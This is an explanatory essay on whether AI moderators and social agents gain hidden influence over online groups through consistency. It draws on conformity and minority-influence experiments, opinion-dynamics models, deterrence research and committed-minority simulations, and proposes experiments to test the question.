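# Does the perfect consistency of AI agents give them hidden influence over groups?

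## What consistency and influence mean here

Conformity is the tendency of people to match what they say, do or believe to the people around them. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1930s, mostly by testing how people influence other people. Online groups now include AI social agents, meaning software that acts as a participant, facilitator or moderator. Such an agent does not get tired or lose its temper, and its operators expect it to apply the same norms every time. The question is whether that consistency makes a group conform more than it would under a human moderator, and whether the members would notice.

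A discussion group that only allows posts about a town's history could be moderated by software or by a volunteer. The software removes every off-topic post, at any hour, and leaves the same two sentences in its place. The volunteer removes most off-topic posts but lets some pass because she is asleep or likes the joke, and she is sometimes short with people who argue. If members strayed off topic much less after a year under the software, many people would credit its consistency, but that word covers at least four different things in this example, and a moderator could have any one of them without the others.

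### Four kinds of consistency

Steadiness means treating like cases alike, whatever the occasion or person. The software is steady if it removes posts about this year's parking fines whether a newcomer or a founding member wrote them, which the volunteer does not do. A moderator can be steady but inaccurate, for example by removing every post about the old railway in the mistaken belief that trains are a separate hobby.

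Immovability means not changing one's position in response to what others say or do. Suppose a member objects that the railway built the town, and the software allows railway posts from everyone from then on. It has changed its position but is still consistent, because it treats like cases alike. The volunteer could be immovable but inconsistent, refusing every appeal on principle while missing a third of the posts that break the rule.

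Even temper means keeping the same tone under provocation or after long work. It concerns only manner. A moderator can send the same courteous message each time while removing posts almost at random, and a rude moderator can still enforce the rule on everyone.

Uniformity across copies means that many agents built on one model behave alike, whether in one group or many. If the same software moderates four hundred history groups, a member who dislikes its limits on posts will find the same limits in the next group, whereas four hundred volunteers would each have set slightly different ones. Copies can be uniform without being steady. If the model is harsher on posts with spelling mistakes, every copy will show the same inconsistency in how it treats otherwise similar posts. Several copies may also participate in a single group and agree with one another.

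### Evidence, approval and Asch's lines

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published in 1955 by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, distinguished two kinds of influence in terms researchers still use. Informational influence is going along with others because one takes them as evidence of what is true. Normative influence is going along with them to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. When a member of the history group stops posting about parking, the influence is informational if the removals have taught him what the group is for, and normative if he stops because a public removal notice is embarrassing.

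The change can also be shallow or deep. Public compliance is outward agreement without a change of private belief. Conversion is a change of private belief, often delayed and not shown in public. Serge Moscovici claimed that minorities who never change their answer have this effect. Kelman likewise separated temporary, superficial changes from lasting ones that people build into their beliefs and values. Textbooks tend to link depth to motive. The chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, for instance, describes informational influence as normally leading to private acceptance. That is a fair rule of thumb, though the best-known experiment on conformity does not fit it neatly.

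In that experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds these confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject spoke near the end. The lines differed by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging without the group erred less than 1 per cent of the time. Against the unanimous group, 123 subjects erred on 36.8 per cent of those 12 rounds, though about a quarter of them never gave in. Newer experiments give similar figures. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) cites a recent replication with a rate of 33 per cent.

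Subjects made only a quarter as many errors when they had one ally in the room who answered correctly. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when the dissenter picked a line further off than the majority's. When the ally joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had an ally. The size of the majority mattered less. Subjects erred on 3.6 per cent of rounds with one opponent, 31.8 per cent with three, and 31.2 per cent with fifteen.

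The volunteer's lapses in the history group are breaks in unanimity only by analogy. Each lapse might suggest that the rule is open to question, but a post that slips through at night isn't a second person taking a stand, as Asch's ally was.

Most of the yielding was public compliance. Asch's full account of the experiments, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), describes a version in which the majority spoke aloud but the subject wrote his answers down. Errors dropped to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the usual rate, though with only 14 subjects. Even these answers were not fully private, because 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers. Some subjects in the main experiment did conclude "I am wrong, they are right", which is informational influence, because they took the group's answers as evidence. But the influence did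 not last. When Asch showed yielding subjects some of the same lines again in the interview afterwards, they judged them correctly, and a few were astonished at what they had said a quarter of an hour before.

Asch's majority was consistent in some ways and not in others. Its members never changed an answer under challenge, and they all answered alike, as copies of one agent might. They also stayed even-tempered, because Asch told them to speak clearly and firmly, not to look at the subject and not to feign surprise. In his earlier experiments the majority had played a more active part, and as far as he could judge the results were the same, so the pressure did not need a show of displeasure. But the majority's answers changed when the same sets of lines came up again. It matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches on the first occasion and with one of 4¼ inches on the next. Subjects seldom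 remarked on the repetition, so this doesn't test the effect of steadiness, but it does mean that a group can exert a good deal of pressure without giving the same answer each time it sees the same lines. Persistence added little. In a version with 36 rigged rounds, errors ran at 37.6 per cent and showed no clear rise after the first round.

Deutsch and Gerard reran the experiment to separate the two motives. They put some students behind partitions, where each answered by pressing a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Over 24 rigged rounds, students averaged 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. Deutsch and Gerard took the remaining errors to be largely informational. They then told other students, equally anonymous, that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, the sense of belonging to a group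 more than doubled the average, to 12.47 errors. Seven of these 15 students mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others.

In the same paper, Deutsch and Gerard wrote that a person judging which of two lines is longer might well defer to a measuring instrument, but that the influence would probably run one way and could hardly be called normative, except very indirectly. A software moderator in a discussion group is a harder case because it addresses people in front of others and can remove their messages. A member may not care about the software's judgment of him but may care a great deal about the people who see its notice.

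### What "hidden" could mean

In the plainest sense, influence is hidden when people do not notice it. Asch asked 58 of his subjects how often they had gone along with the others against their own first choice. Nearly all who had yielded gave too low a number, and some who had yielded ten or twelve times remembered only one or two. Subjects with an ally liked him but denied that he had made them independent. Asch suspected that most of the underestimates came from unwillingness to admit something unpleasant, so those subjects may have known that they had yielded more often than they said.

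*Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) examined a less embarrassing subject, saving energy. In a telephone survey, 810 Californians rated "other people are doing it" as the least important of four reasons for using less energy. Yet their beliefs about other people's efforts predicted their own reported effort best, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.06 for beliefs about protecting the environment and 0.03 for beliefs about saving money. The correlation alone proves little, because thrifty people may simply assume that their neighbours are thrifty. The field experiment that followed is stronger evidence. Information about what others did changed behaviour most, and people again rated it the least motivating.

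Influence can also be hidden when people notice the message but attribute it to the group. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read remarks from a five-person focus group on preserving open land. Students who read one favourable remark by a man called Jim rated the group's support at 4.66 on average on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.43 for those who read three favourable remarks by Jim, and 6.22 for those who read three by three different people. The pattern held among the students who correctly recalled how many people had spoken, so they had not just mistaken Jim for several people.

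According to the paper's summary, one person repeating himself has on average 90 per cent of the effect of three people. That figure seems to compare the raw ratings. In this experiment, Jim's repetition raised ratings above the single-remark level by about half as much as three speakers did. In a second experiment, about hiring a chief executive, repetition raised them at least as much as three speakers did. Readers who already knew where a group stood could discount the repetition. But in a test at Princeton, where students knew the campus opposed professional schools, students stopped discounting it after five minutes of reading something else.

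The history group's removal notice comes from one source but appears hundreds of times, and members may come to think it reflects the group's view. Extending this from Jim to a moderator is a guess, though, because Weaver and colleagues used arguments from an ordinary member, each worded differently, and people may discount a form letter more easily.

Finally, members may see the influence but find no single act to object to. When the software moderates the history group, each removal follows the rule. A member who complains gets a correct answer and cannot point to a rude reply or a friend's post that stayed up, as members can with the volunteer. The software's effect lies in its decisions taken together, in the subjects that nobody raises any more, and somebody would have to count posts over months to show it. Neither Asch nor Weaver and colleagues tested for this. Testing for it would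 require different evidence, such as whether members who feel that the group has narrowed can name a decision they would reverse.

### The comparison that would answer the question

The right experiment would vary only consistency and keep the rule, the wording of the notices and the rate of correct decisions the same. To test steadiness, both moderators have to make mistakes, because a moderator who never errs on a clear rule is automatically steady. Suppose each handles 200 posts and gets 180 right. The steady one wrongly removes all 20 posts about the railway. The unsteady one also wrongly removes 20 posts, but takes a few from each subject and leaves similar posts up. Accuracy and the number of removals are then equal, and only the treatment of like cases differs.

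The experimenter would run both sets of decisions under two labels, human volunteer and AI, which makes four conditions. If steadiness raises conformity equally under both labels, the influence comes from consistency rather than from being a machine. If steadiness raises conformity more under the AI label, that would mean people give a machine's steadiness extra weight. If only the label makes a difference, consistency is not the cause. The experimenter should measure what members post, what they say in private immediately afterward and some weeks later, what they think the group's opinion is, and what they think influenced them. The other kinds of consistency need their own versions of the experiment. For example, a test of even temper has to let the wording vary, and a test of immovability needs a moderator who sometimes grants an appeal.

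No known study compares a steady AI moderator with an equally steady human one in this way. The usual substitute is to compare an AI with a human, but the two differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of consistency. In the history group, the software removes more posts than the volunteer does, works at all hours, never loses its temper, uses fixed wording and carries a label that may suggest competence or neutrality. If the group's members keep to the subject, the software's strictness alone could explain it. The same problem affects records from real communities such as Reddit, where bots and volunteers moderate side by side.

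Finding no difference would not settle the question either, because the ingredients may have opposite effects. Capuano and Chekroun describe experiments in which a majority's anger made people feel more rejected and encouraged them to leave if another group was open to them. A moderator that never gets angry might therefore put less normative pressure on members, but its steadiness might add pressure, and the two effects could cancel out.

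## Experiments on people who never change their answer

Psychologists have varied consistency in experiments with people. In the best-known ones, Serge Moscovici reversed Asch's design by putting two confederates among four real participants. He tested whether a minority without status or expertise could sway the others by sticking to its answer.

### Green answers to blue slides

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux published the most famous version in 1969. Each group of six first took a colour test, which showed that everyone had normal vision, so nobody could later attribute a strange answer to colour blindness. They then judged the colour of 36 slides, which were all blue and varied only in brightness. In some groups both confederates called every slide "green", while in others they called two-thirds of the slides "green" and the rest "blue". The study notes in tutor2u's *Minority Influence*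 give the sample as 172 women.

*Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), reports that participants who sat with the consistent pair answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, or on about three slides out of 36. With the inconsistent pair the figure was 1.25 per cent, which did not differ reliably from the 0.25 per cent in control groups without confederates. The consistent pair's effect was real but small, since more than nine answers in ten were still "blue" and Asch's majorities had produced errors more than four times as often.

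The inconsistent pair also said "green" on 24 slides instead of 36, so participants heard a third fewer wrong answers. That is unlikely to explain the result, because participants' own "green" answers fell by 85 per cent. But the experiment can't show whether steadiness or immovability influenced participants, because the pair that always said "green" had both traits and the other pair seemed to have neither.

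Afterwards, in what they believed was a separate study of vision, the participants individually named the colours of disks that ranged from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent pair called some disks green that people usually see as closer to blue, while those who had sat with the inconsistent pair did not. The shift was more common among participants who had never said "green" in the group. Moscovici took this as a sign that the minority had changed how people saw colours, even when they refused to agree with it aloud. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence V*, later conceded that the evidence was "not entirely convincing", because participants who had heard "green" so often might have picked up the word without seeing anything differently.

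Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, used the same task to compare minorities with majorities. A consistent minority drew "green" answers 10.07 per cent of the time and an inconsistent one 0.75 per cent. A consistent, unanimous majority drew 40.16 per cent, and a less consistent majority 12.07 per cent. They concluded that consistency was the main factor behind the influence of both. Consistency clearly mattered to both, but calling it the main factor is harder to defend when a consistent majority had four times the effect of a consistent minority. Only the consistent minority had an effect on the colour test that followed.

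### Conversion theory and the afterimage

Moscovici built these results into conversion theory, which starts from how people respond to disagreement. When a majority gives an odd answer, people assume the answer is probably right and wonder why they don't see what the others see. They think about the group and hardly look at the slide. They may go along in public, but once the group has gone, they judge the slide as they did before.

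When a minority gives an unusual answer, people at first assume it is wrong. If the minority persists, and seems confident and unwilling to compromise, they start to wonder whether it might be right, and they examine the slide to check. They still avoid agreeing aloud, because that would make them deviants too. But after trying to see what the minority sees, they may begin to see it a little. *The social psychology of minority influence* (Mugny and Pérez, 1991) describes the usual result as weak or even negative influence in public, followed by change that appears later, in private or on related questions.

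If the theory is right, consistent minorities have a hidden influence that people neither show nor know about. Moscovici and Personnaz looked for this influence in afterimages. People who look at a colour for a while and then at a white screen see its complement, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. If a minority had made participants see blue as greener, their afterimages should drift towards red-purple. Participants who did not know about complementary colours could not produce this drift by repeating a word they had heard.

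The subjects were 46 women at the University of Paris, each paired with one confederate. They first wrote down the colour of the slide and of the afterimage in private. The experimenter then falsely told subjects in the majority condition that 81.8 per cent of people in earlier studies had seen green, like the confederate, and told those in the minority condition that only 18.2 per cent had. The confederate said "green" aloud on 15 trials, and then both women made more private judgments. Finally, the confederate left, claiming an urgent appointment, and the subject made the last five judgments alone.

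Few subjects ever called the slide green, and this did not differ between conditions. Their afterimages moved towards red-purple in the minority condition, most clearly after the confederate had left, but not in the majority or control conditions. In a second experiment with 28 subjects, the average rating on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple rose from 5.10 to 6.59 with a minority source and fell from 5.06 to 4.71 with a majority source. No subject in the first experiment admitted to being influenced. Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

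Even at face value, though, this study does not test consistency, because the confederate said "green" every time in both conditions and subjects rated her as equally consistent in both. The conditions differed in how many other people supposedly agreed with her.

The attempts to repeat the study weakened the case for the theory. Butera and colleagues describe two of them. Doms and Van Avermaet found the afterimage shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo tested only minorities and found the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Both teams suggested that an odd answer makes people look harder at the slide, whoever gives it.

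Robin Martin later tested that explanation. By Moscovici and Personnaz's own description, the original slide let through light up to 540 nanometres, well into the green part of the spectrum, so people who looked at it more closely might have seen more green because some green was there. Martin reasoned that with a pure blue slide, closer attention should shift the afterimage the other way, towards the complement of blue. It did, whether a majority or a minority had supposedly given the odd answer.

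Moscovici and Personnaz had seen the first replication before their own paper went to print. They replied that it confirmed their result for minorities and that the confederate's departure might explain the result for majorities. They added that even a complete failure to replicate would not prove the two kinds of influence identical: "There are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." That may be so, but the afterimage is now weak evidence for unconscious conversion. An odd answer that makes people look again has influenced them without converting them to the speaker's view.

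Results from two other tasks fit conversion theory better than the afterimage results do, although neither experiment varied consistency. In 2003 studies summarised by Butera and colleagues, Tafani, Souchet and colleagues exposed people to a majority or a minority that defined drugs in an unusual way. The majority won more open agreement, but the minority produced more change in people's underlying idea of what a drug is, and that change was still there ten days later. Personnaz and Guillon recorded discussions about abortion and played them back to participants, who said what they had thought and felt at each point. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of people facing a minority were increasingly about its arguments, while those of people facing a majority were increasingly about their relations with it.

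### Patterned answers and flexible slogans

People can be consistent without always repeating the same answer, as Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki showed in 1974 with bright and dim blue slides. They let participants name every colour they saw. In one condition, the two confederates always said "green". In two others, they called the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue, or the reverse. According to Butera and colleagues, participants thought the confederates who followed a pattern were more confident than those who always said "green", and gave more "green" answers themselves when the confederates followed a pattern. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*, a student guide, adds that confederates whose answers followed brightness influenced participants on about a fifth of trials, while those whose answers varied without a pattern had no influence.

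So people can see a source as consistent even when its answers change, as long as the changes follow something they can see. A patterned answer also shows that the speaker is looking at the slides, which "green" 36 times in a row does not. Part of the advantage may come from "green-blue" being closer to the truth than "green" and so easier to accept. But that can't explain why the patternless confederates failed, if they used the same two answers.

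In experiments reported in 1982, Gabriel Mugny tested whether rigidity also limits a consistent minority's influence. Participants read texts from minority groups such as ecologists and antimilitarists. Mugny kept the demands consistent and changed only the slogans around them. A rigid group declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, whereas a flexible group was "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers judged both groups equally consistent, but the flexible one generally won more open agreement. On indirect measures the two usually did equally well. Rigidity reduced a group's influence most when readers could attribute it to the members' psychology, and in a few studies readers moved away from the position of a group that seemed dogmatic.

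Mugny thought a minority must refuse to compromise with those who make the rules, or nobody will recognise it as an alternative, but does better to negotiate with the ordinary people who live under those rules. In the history group, the volunteer who writes "I'd rather we kept parking for another forum" and the software that posts its two fixed sentences may be enforcing the same rule. Mugny's results suggest that members would agree more readily with the volunteer, at least in public. But that difference would come from how the rule was expressed, and an AI moderator could write the volunteer's sentence just as easily.

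### Numbers, strength and immediacy

Another school of psychologists doubted that minority influence needed its own theory. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argued that the influence of any source depends on the product of its strength (status, power or ability), its immediacy (how close it is in space or time) and the number of people in it. The effect of number is given by I = sN^t, where I is the impact, N the number of people, s the impact of one person in that situation and t an exponent below one. Because t is below one, each extra person adds less impact than the one before.

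They supported this with a field experiment at Ohio State University. Over a thousand people signed questionnaires about local newspapers that already had signatures under "Yes" or "No". A single signature won over 20 per cent of those who would otherwise have answered the other way. The best-fitting formula, 24N^0.38 for N signatures, gives about 62 per cent for twelve. The earlier signers were strangers and were not present. Later work raised doubts about the shape of the curve. Butera and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Bond in which curves of this kind fitted no better than a straight line, except in studies with very specific features.

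In a group with two sides, each side's influence is divided by the strength, immediacy and number of the people it is trying to persuade. Two confederates facing four participants should therefore have a modest effect, much smaller than that of a majority facing one or two people. Moscovici and Lage found roughly this pattern, and explaining it requires no special process for minorities. Latané and Wolf thought a powerless minority could completely change the majority's mind only if its position was demonstrably better, like that of the child who said the emperor had no clothes.

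However, number and immediacy cannot explain the difference between the two pairs in the 1969 experiment, because both pairs had two members and sat with the participants. That leaves strength, which Latané and Wolf agree behavioural style can increase. They suggest that behavioural style may be the only way for a powerless minority to gain enough strength to have a noticeable effect. Their account therefore keeps consistency as one factor among several, but it gives no way to predict how much strength consistency adds without running the experiment.

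In 1994, Wendy Wood and four colleagues published a synthesis of 97 experiments, the broadest evidence on the dispute. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises its findings. Compared with people who received no message, those who heard from a minority showed small to moderate agreement with it, and it made no difference whether they answered in public or in private. They moved significantly more on indirect private measures, where they were less aware that their answers were related to the message. For example, if the minority had argued that corporations are to blame for pollution, an indirect question might ask whether individuals are.

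Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct measures, both public and private, but the two did not differ on indirect measures. Latané and Wolf were therefore right that greater numbers bring more influence, but only on direct measures. Moscovici was right that minorities have more influence than people openly admit, but the synthesis did not support his claim that majorities produce only outward agreement. All these comparisons are between minorities and majorities, so they don't isolate the effect of consistency.

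Wood and colleagues argue instead that direct and indirect influence differ because people do not want to side with a group they look down on, even privately. The difference was clear when the minority was an unusual social group, such as a feminist group that organised protest marches. When experimenters described the minority only as a percentage of the population, direct and indirect influence were about equal. Their own two experiments also fit this explanation. In the first, students at Texas A&M University moved towards the view of most of their fellow students only if being a student there mattered to how they saw themselves. In the second, people who defined themselves against a minority moved away from an opinion they already held when they learned that the minority shared it.

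*Minority Influence* (Prislin, 2022) puts the number of studies in this field at 271. It concludes that minorities do influence others, but only in a narrow set of circumstances, and mainly by making the majority question whether it is right. Most of the studies tested isolated people who read or heard a message. In groups whose members talked to each other and had to reach a joint decision, minorities often changed what people said in public. An online discussion group is more like these groups than like the people naming colours in the slide experiments, so the small percentages from those experiments may overstate or understate a minority's influence online.

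### What a machine risks by holding out

All these experiments used people, or groups that participants believed to consist of people. One common explanation of why consistency works assumes that observers think they are dealing with people. Everyone knows that groups tend to reject members who persist in disagreeing. When someone repeats an unpopular answer anyway, observers look for a reason, and the obvious one is that the person really believes it. That belief is some evidence that there is something to see, so they look again. Latané and Wolf report that Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott inferred from this in 1977 that a larger minority has less to fear from the group, so observers should give each member less credit for conviction.

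A machine has nothing comparable to lose. Suppose an AI agent in the history group insists forty times that an old photograph shows the corn exchange, while everyone else thinks it is the town hall. Other members may be annoyed, but the agent will not lose friends or worry about it. They can explain its persistence by its design, without supposing that it has noticed anything about the building. Without the risk a person would take, the agent's persistence should not convince members that it is sure of its answer, and they would have less reason to look at the photograph again.

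Two further findings suggest that an AI agent is in a weak position to influence a group. First, in an experiment with lines like Asch's, which Mugny reported in 1984, a minority lost its usual indirect influence when the experimenter told participants that the task involved optical illusions, which gave them an easy explanation for the minority's error. People can explain an AI agent's answer at least as easily by deciding that the software got it wrong. Second, Moscovici normally used two confederates because participants could dismiss one as an eccentric but would find it harder to explain away two independent people who agreed. Two agents built on one model are not independent, so a group member who knows this has little reason to give the second agent's answer extra weight.

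Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued the other side in the 1990s. Their thesis, that "computers are social actors", was that people apply social habits to computers without believing that computers are people. In one of their experiments, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. People who are polite to a computer in this way may also credit it with convictions it does not have. But the habit may not be permanent. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the study, published in 2023, people no longer showed this politeness to a desktop computer. Heyselaar suggested that the effect might hold only for new kinds of technology, in which case it could still occur with conversational AI.

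The argument that dissenters persuade because they take a risk is also less secure than it looks, even when the dissenter is human. In the first afterimage experiment, subjects thought the confederate was sure of herself whether 18.2 or 81.8 per cent of earlier participants supposedly agreed with her, although she risked far less in the second case. They found her somewhat more convincing when she was in the minority, but the difference fell short of statistical significance. When Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott varied the size of a minority that called blue slides "blue-green", three people had more influence than one or two, although each of the three had less to fear. The larger number may have outweighed any credit they lost by taking less risk. Still, neither result is what one would expect if people mainly noticed the risk of dissenting.

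Consistency could also persuade people without suggesting conviction. In the 1974 experiment, the patterned confederates' answers followed the brightness of the slides, so anyone could see that they were responding to something real. People can make the same inference about a thermometer, which has no convictions. If the AI agent says "corn exchange" for every photograph with a particular arched doorway and "town hall" for the rest, members may check the doorway whether or not they think the agent believes anything. This seems the most plausible way for Moscovici's effect to carry over to machines, but it wouldn't work for an agent that gives every photograph the same answer, because that agent offers no such clue.

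An experiment could separate these possibilities by having three speakers give the same consistent answers. The speakers would be a person whose name the group knows, a person who answers anonymously and will never meet the others, and a machine. If influence depends on what a dissenter risks socially, the anonymous person should lose influence along with the machine. If only the machine loses influence, people must be discounting it for some other reason.

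A moderator is different because it has authority. Researchers usually define a minority as having no special competence or status, and Moscovici's confederates had no power over anyone who disagreed with them, whereas the history group's software can delete a post. In Latané and Wolf's terms, that power is strength, which should increase the moderator's influence even if members see no conviction behind it. In Mugny's terms, the moderator is one of the rule-makers, and the minority is the member who keeps posting about parking. Conversion theory suggests that members would follow the moderator outwardly without thinking much about whether it is right. Moscovici's work therefore gives little reason to expect a steady AI moderator to change private beliefs in the way he claimed minorities do. It applies more closely to an agent that joins as an ordinary member and holds an unpopular view.

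## Mathematical models of a group member who never moves

Moscovici's slide experiment could not separate steadiness from immovability. A mathematical model can, at least for imaginary people who follow its rules.

### Averaging with someone who won't budge

In statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person's opinion is a number. In every round, each person replaces their number with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Later researchers added members who never change their opinion. In DeGroot's terms, such a member gives all the weight to its own opinion. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) traces the idea of adding these members to a 2003 paper by Mobilia.

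A simplified version needs only two numbers. Suppose members of the history group rate how strictly the group should keep to the town's past, from 0 (post anything) to 100 (history only). Let m be the members' average and s the AI agent's position. In each round, the members move a share w of the gap towards the agent, and the agent moves a share v of the gap towards them:

new m = m + w(s − m)

new s = s + v(m − s)

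Multiply the first line by v and the second by w, add them, and the gap terms cancel. So vm + ws never changes, however long the discussion lasts. The gap itself shrinks by a share v + w each round, until both sides settle at

(v·m0 + w·s0) / (v + w)

where m0 and s0 are the starting positions.

Say the members start at 20, the agent starts at 80, and w is 0.05. If v is also 0.05, they meet at the midpoint, 50. If v is 0.01, they settle at 70, five sixths of the way to the agent. If v is 0, the members end at 80, covering half the gap in about 14 rounds and nine tenths of it in 45. The agent's weak influence each round is enough to bring them all the way because nothing pulls them back. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) gives the general result that, in a connected network with one fully stubborn agent, or several who agree, everyone else eventually converges on that opinion, whatever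 their starting opinions.

If the agent still never responds to the members, but its statements vary at random around 80 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected end point is still 80 because the errors average out. The members' average keeps fluctuating around 80, but with a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, since each round passes on just a twentieth of the latest error. In this model, the agent draws the group to 80 because it never responds to the members, whether or not its statements are steady.

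A human volunteer's lapses may not average out like this, because they are mostly lenient. If the volunteer acts like an 80 four days out of five and like a 50 on the fifth, the members drift to 74. They would also drift to 74 under a perfectly steady moderator at 74, because their final position depends on the moderator's average behaviour.

Steadiness could also matter by increasing w if, as Moscovici thought, people give more weight to someone who always says the same thing. With a single immovable agent, a larger w would only make the members reach its position sooner. It would change where they end up if something else were also pulling on them, such as a founding member who refuses to move. The members would then settle between the two, closer to whichever has more weight.

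Most people are a little like that founding member, because they have reasons of their own that don't disappear when someone disagrees. If members keep giving weight a to their original view and weight w to the agent's, they stop a share w/(w + a) of the way to the agent. This helps explain why the classic experiments look so unlike the basic model. If we loosely treat the 8.42 per cent of "green" answers that Moscovici's consistent pair drew as the distance participants moved, participants gave what they saw about eleven times as much weight as the pair's answers. In Asch's experiments, they gave it less than twice as much weight as the majority's answers. Asch's subjects also showed no clear drift towards the majority in the longer version of his experiment, whereas people who simply averaged would have kept moving closer. The basic model fits questions that people have no independent way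 to settle, such as how strict a group ought to be, better than questions about what is in front of them.

### Learning a rule from removals

Members also have to work out what a moderator allows, and the moderator's consistency does matter there. Suppose a newcomer to the history group thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a rule against posts about parking. If there is a rule, the moderator removes 60 per cent of these posts, and if there isn't, the moderator still removes 5 per cent of them for other reasons, such as insults.

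A removal is then twelve times as likely if the rule exists (0.60/0.05), so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 12. A parking post that stays up multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If the rule does exist, each parking post the newcomer sees adds on average

0.60 × ln 12 + 0.40 × ln 0.42 = 1.14

to the log of the odds. Getting from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or 4.60, which is about four posts. If the moderator removes 98 per cent of violations, a removal multiplies the odds by 19.6 and each post adds 2.84 on average, so fewer than two posts are enough.

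Two removals in a row would convince the newcomer under either moderator, but the stricter one removes two in a row 96 per cent of the time and the laxer one only 36 per cent. But a lapse by the stricter moderator is more misleading, because a newcomer who expects near-perfect enforcement will take a surviving post as strong evidence that there is no rule. It divides the odds that a rule exists by 47.5, compared with about 2.4 for a lapse by the laxer moderator.

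These two moderators differ in strictness as well as steadiness. To isolate the effect of steadiness, suppose that off-topic posts are split evenly between parking and the railway, and that two moderators each remove half of them overall. The steady one removes 98 per cent of the parking posts and 2 per cent of the railway posts, while the unsteady one removes half of each. The newcomer now needs fewer than two parking posts to recognise the steady moderator's rule, and five or six to recognise the unsteady one's. Steadiness alone therefore makes a rule easier to learn, but it doesn't make the group narrower overall, because members under the steady moderator also learn that they can write about the railway.

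All of this assumes that people can see the removals. If the software deleted posts without leaving a notice, other members would see only the remaining posts and would learn very little, even from perfect enforcement.

### Certainty and severity

A member who knows the rule may still break it. Since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century, criminologists have argued that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence and concludes, more narrowly, that it is the certainty of being caught that deters people.

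Some of the evidence comes from sudden changes in policing. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. In a randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Harsher penalties had much less effect. In Florida, offending hardly fell when people turned 18 and became subject to the adult courts. California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent, but this required the threat of 25 years or more in prison.

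Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught may deter people partly because of how others react. An arrest can bring censure from friends and family whatever the sentence, and that can be a heavier penalty than the legal punishment. The history group's public removal notice could work in the same way, as a small penalty that other members see every time. But certainty deters only people who mind being caught, so a member who doesn't mind losing a post has little reason to stop, however reliably the software removes it.

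The policing studies compare more enforcement with less, whereas speed cameras are closer to a machine that treats like cases alike. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) used records from cameras in Ricany, a town near Prague, which followed more than a million cars over several years. Any car measured at 14 km/h or more above the limit automatically received a ticket. They compared cars just above that threshold with cars just below it. After a ticket, the share of trips above the speed limit fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70 per cent. The effect had not faded two years later. At a higher threshold the fine rose from about $40 to $85, but on average the higher fine made no statistically significant difference.

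The drivers also learned a stricter rule than the one the cameras enforced. They did not know the threshold, and most of those who got a ticket slowed to just below the limit, not realizing they could drive 10 km/h over it without getting another. If members of the history group overgeneralize in the same way, someone who loses a post about parking may also stop posting about buses and roadworks, which the software would have left up, and the removal log would contain no record of that effect.

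Still, the study can't show how much of the effect came from the cameras' consistency, because it doesn't compare the cameras with police officers who let some people off. It only compares ticketed and unticketed drivers under the same cameras.

### How many immovable members it takes

One immovable member is enough to win over the group in an averaging model, but usually not when people choose between two options. Researchers study such choices with the naming game, in which pairs of people try to use the same name for something. In the history group, the choice might be whether to label old photographs "c. 1920" or "1920s". Neither is more correct, but it helps if everyone uses the same one.

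*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analyses a version in which each person knows one or both of two names. A random speaker says one of the names they know. If the listener doesn't know it, they add it. If they do, both people keep only that name. Everyone starts with the old name except a committed minority, who always say the new one and never change.

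A person who hears "1920s" once will know both labels, but will drop "1920s" the next time someone says "c. 1920". When committed members are rare, this usually happens before the new label can take hold. Xie and colleagues found a threshold at which committed members make up about 9.8 per cent of the population. Below it, the time they need to convert everyone grows exponentially with the size of the group, so they practically never succeed in a large group. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically. Just below the threshold, about 65 per cent of the population may still be using only the old label, and just above it that share falls to zero.

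The threshold depends heavily on the model's rules. It falls to about 7 per cent in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), where only the listener changes after each exchange. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when some members are more committed than others. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), people meet in groups instead of pairs and don't always accept a name their group could agree on. In one of that paper's simulations, a single committed person converted a population of 327.

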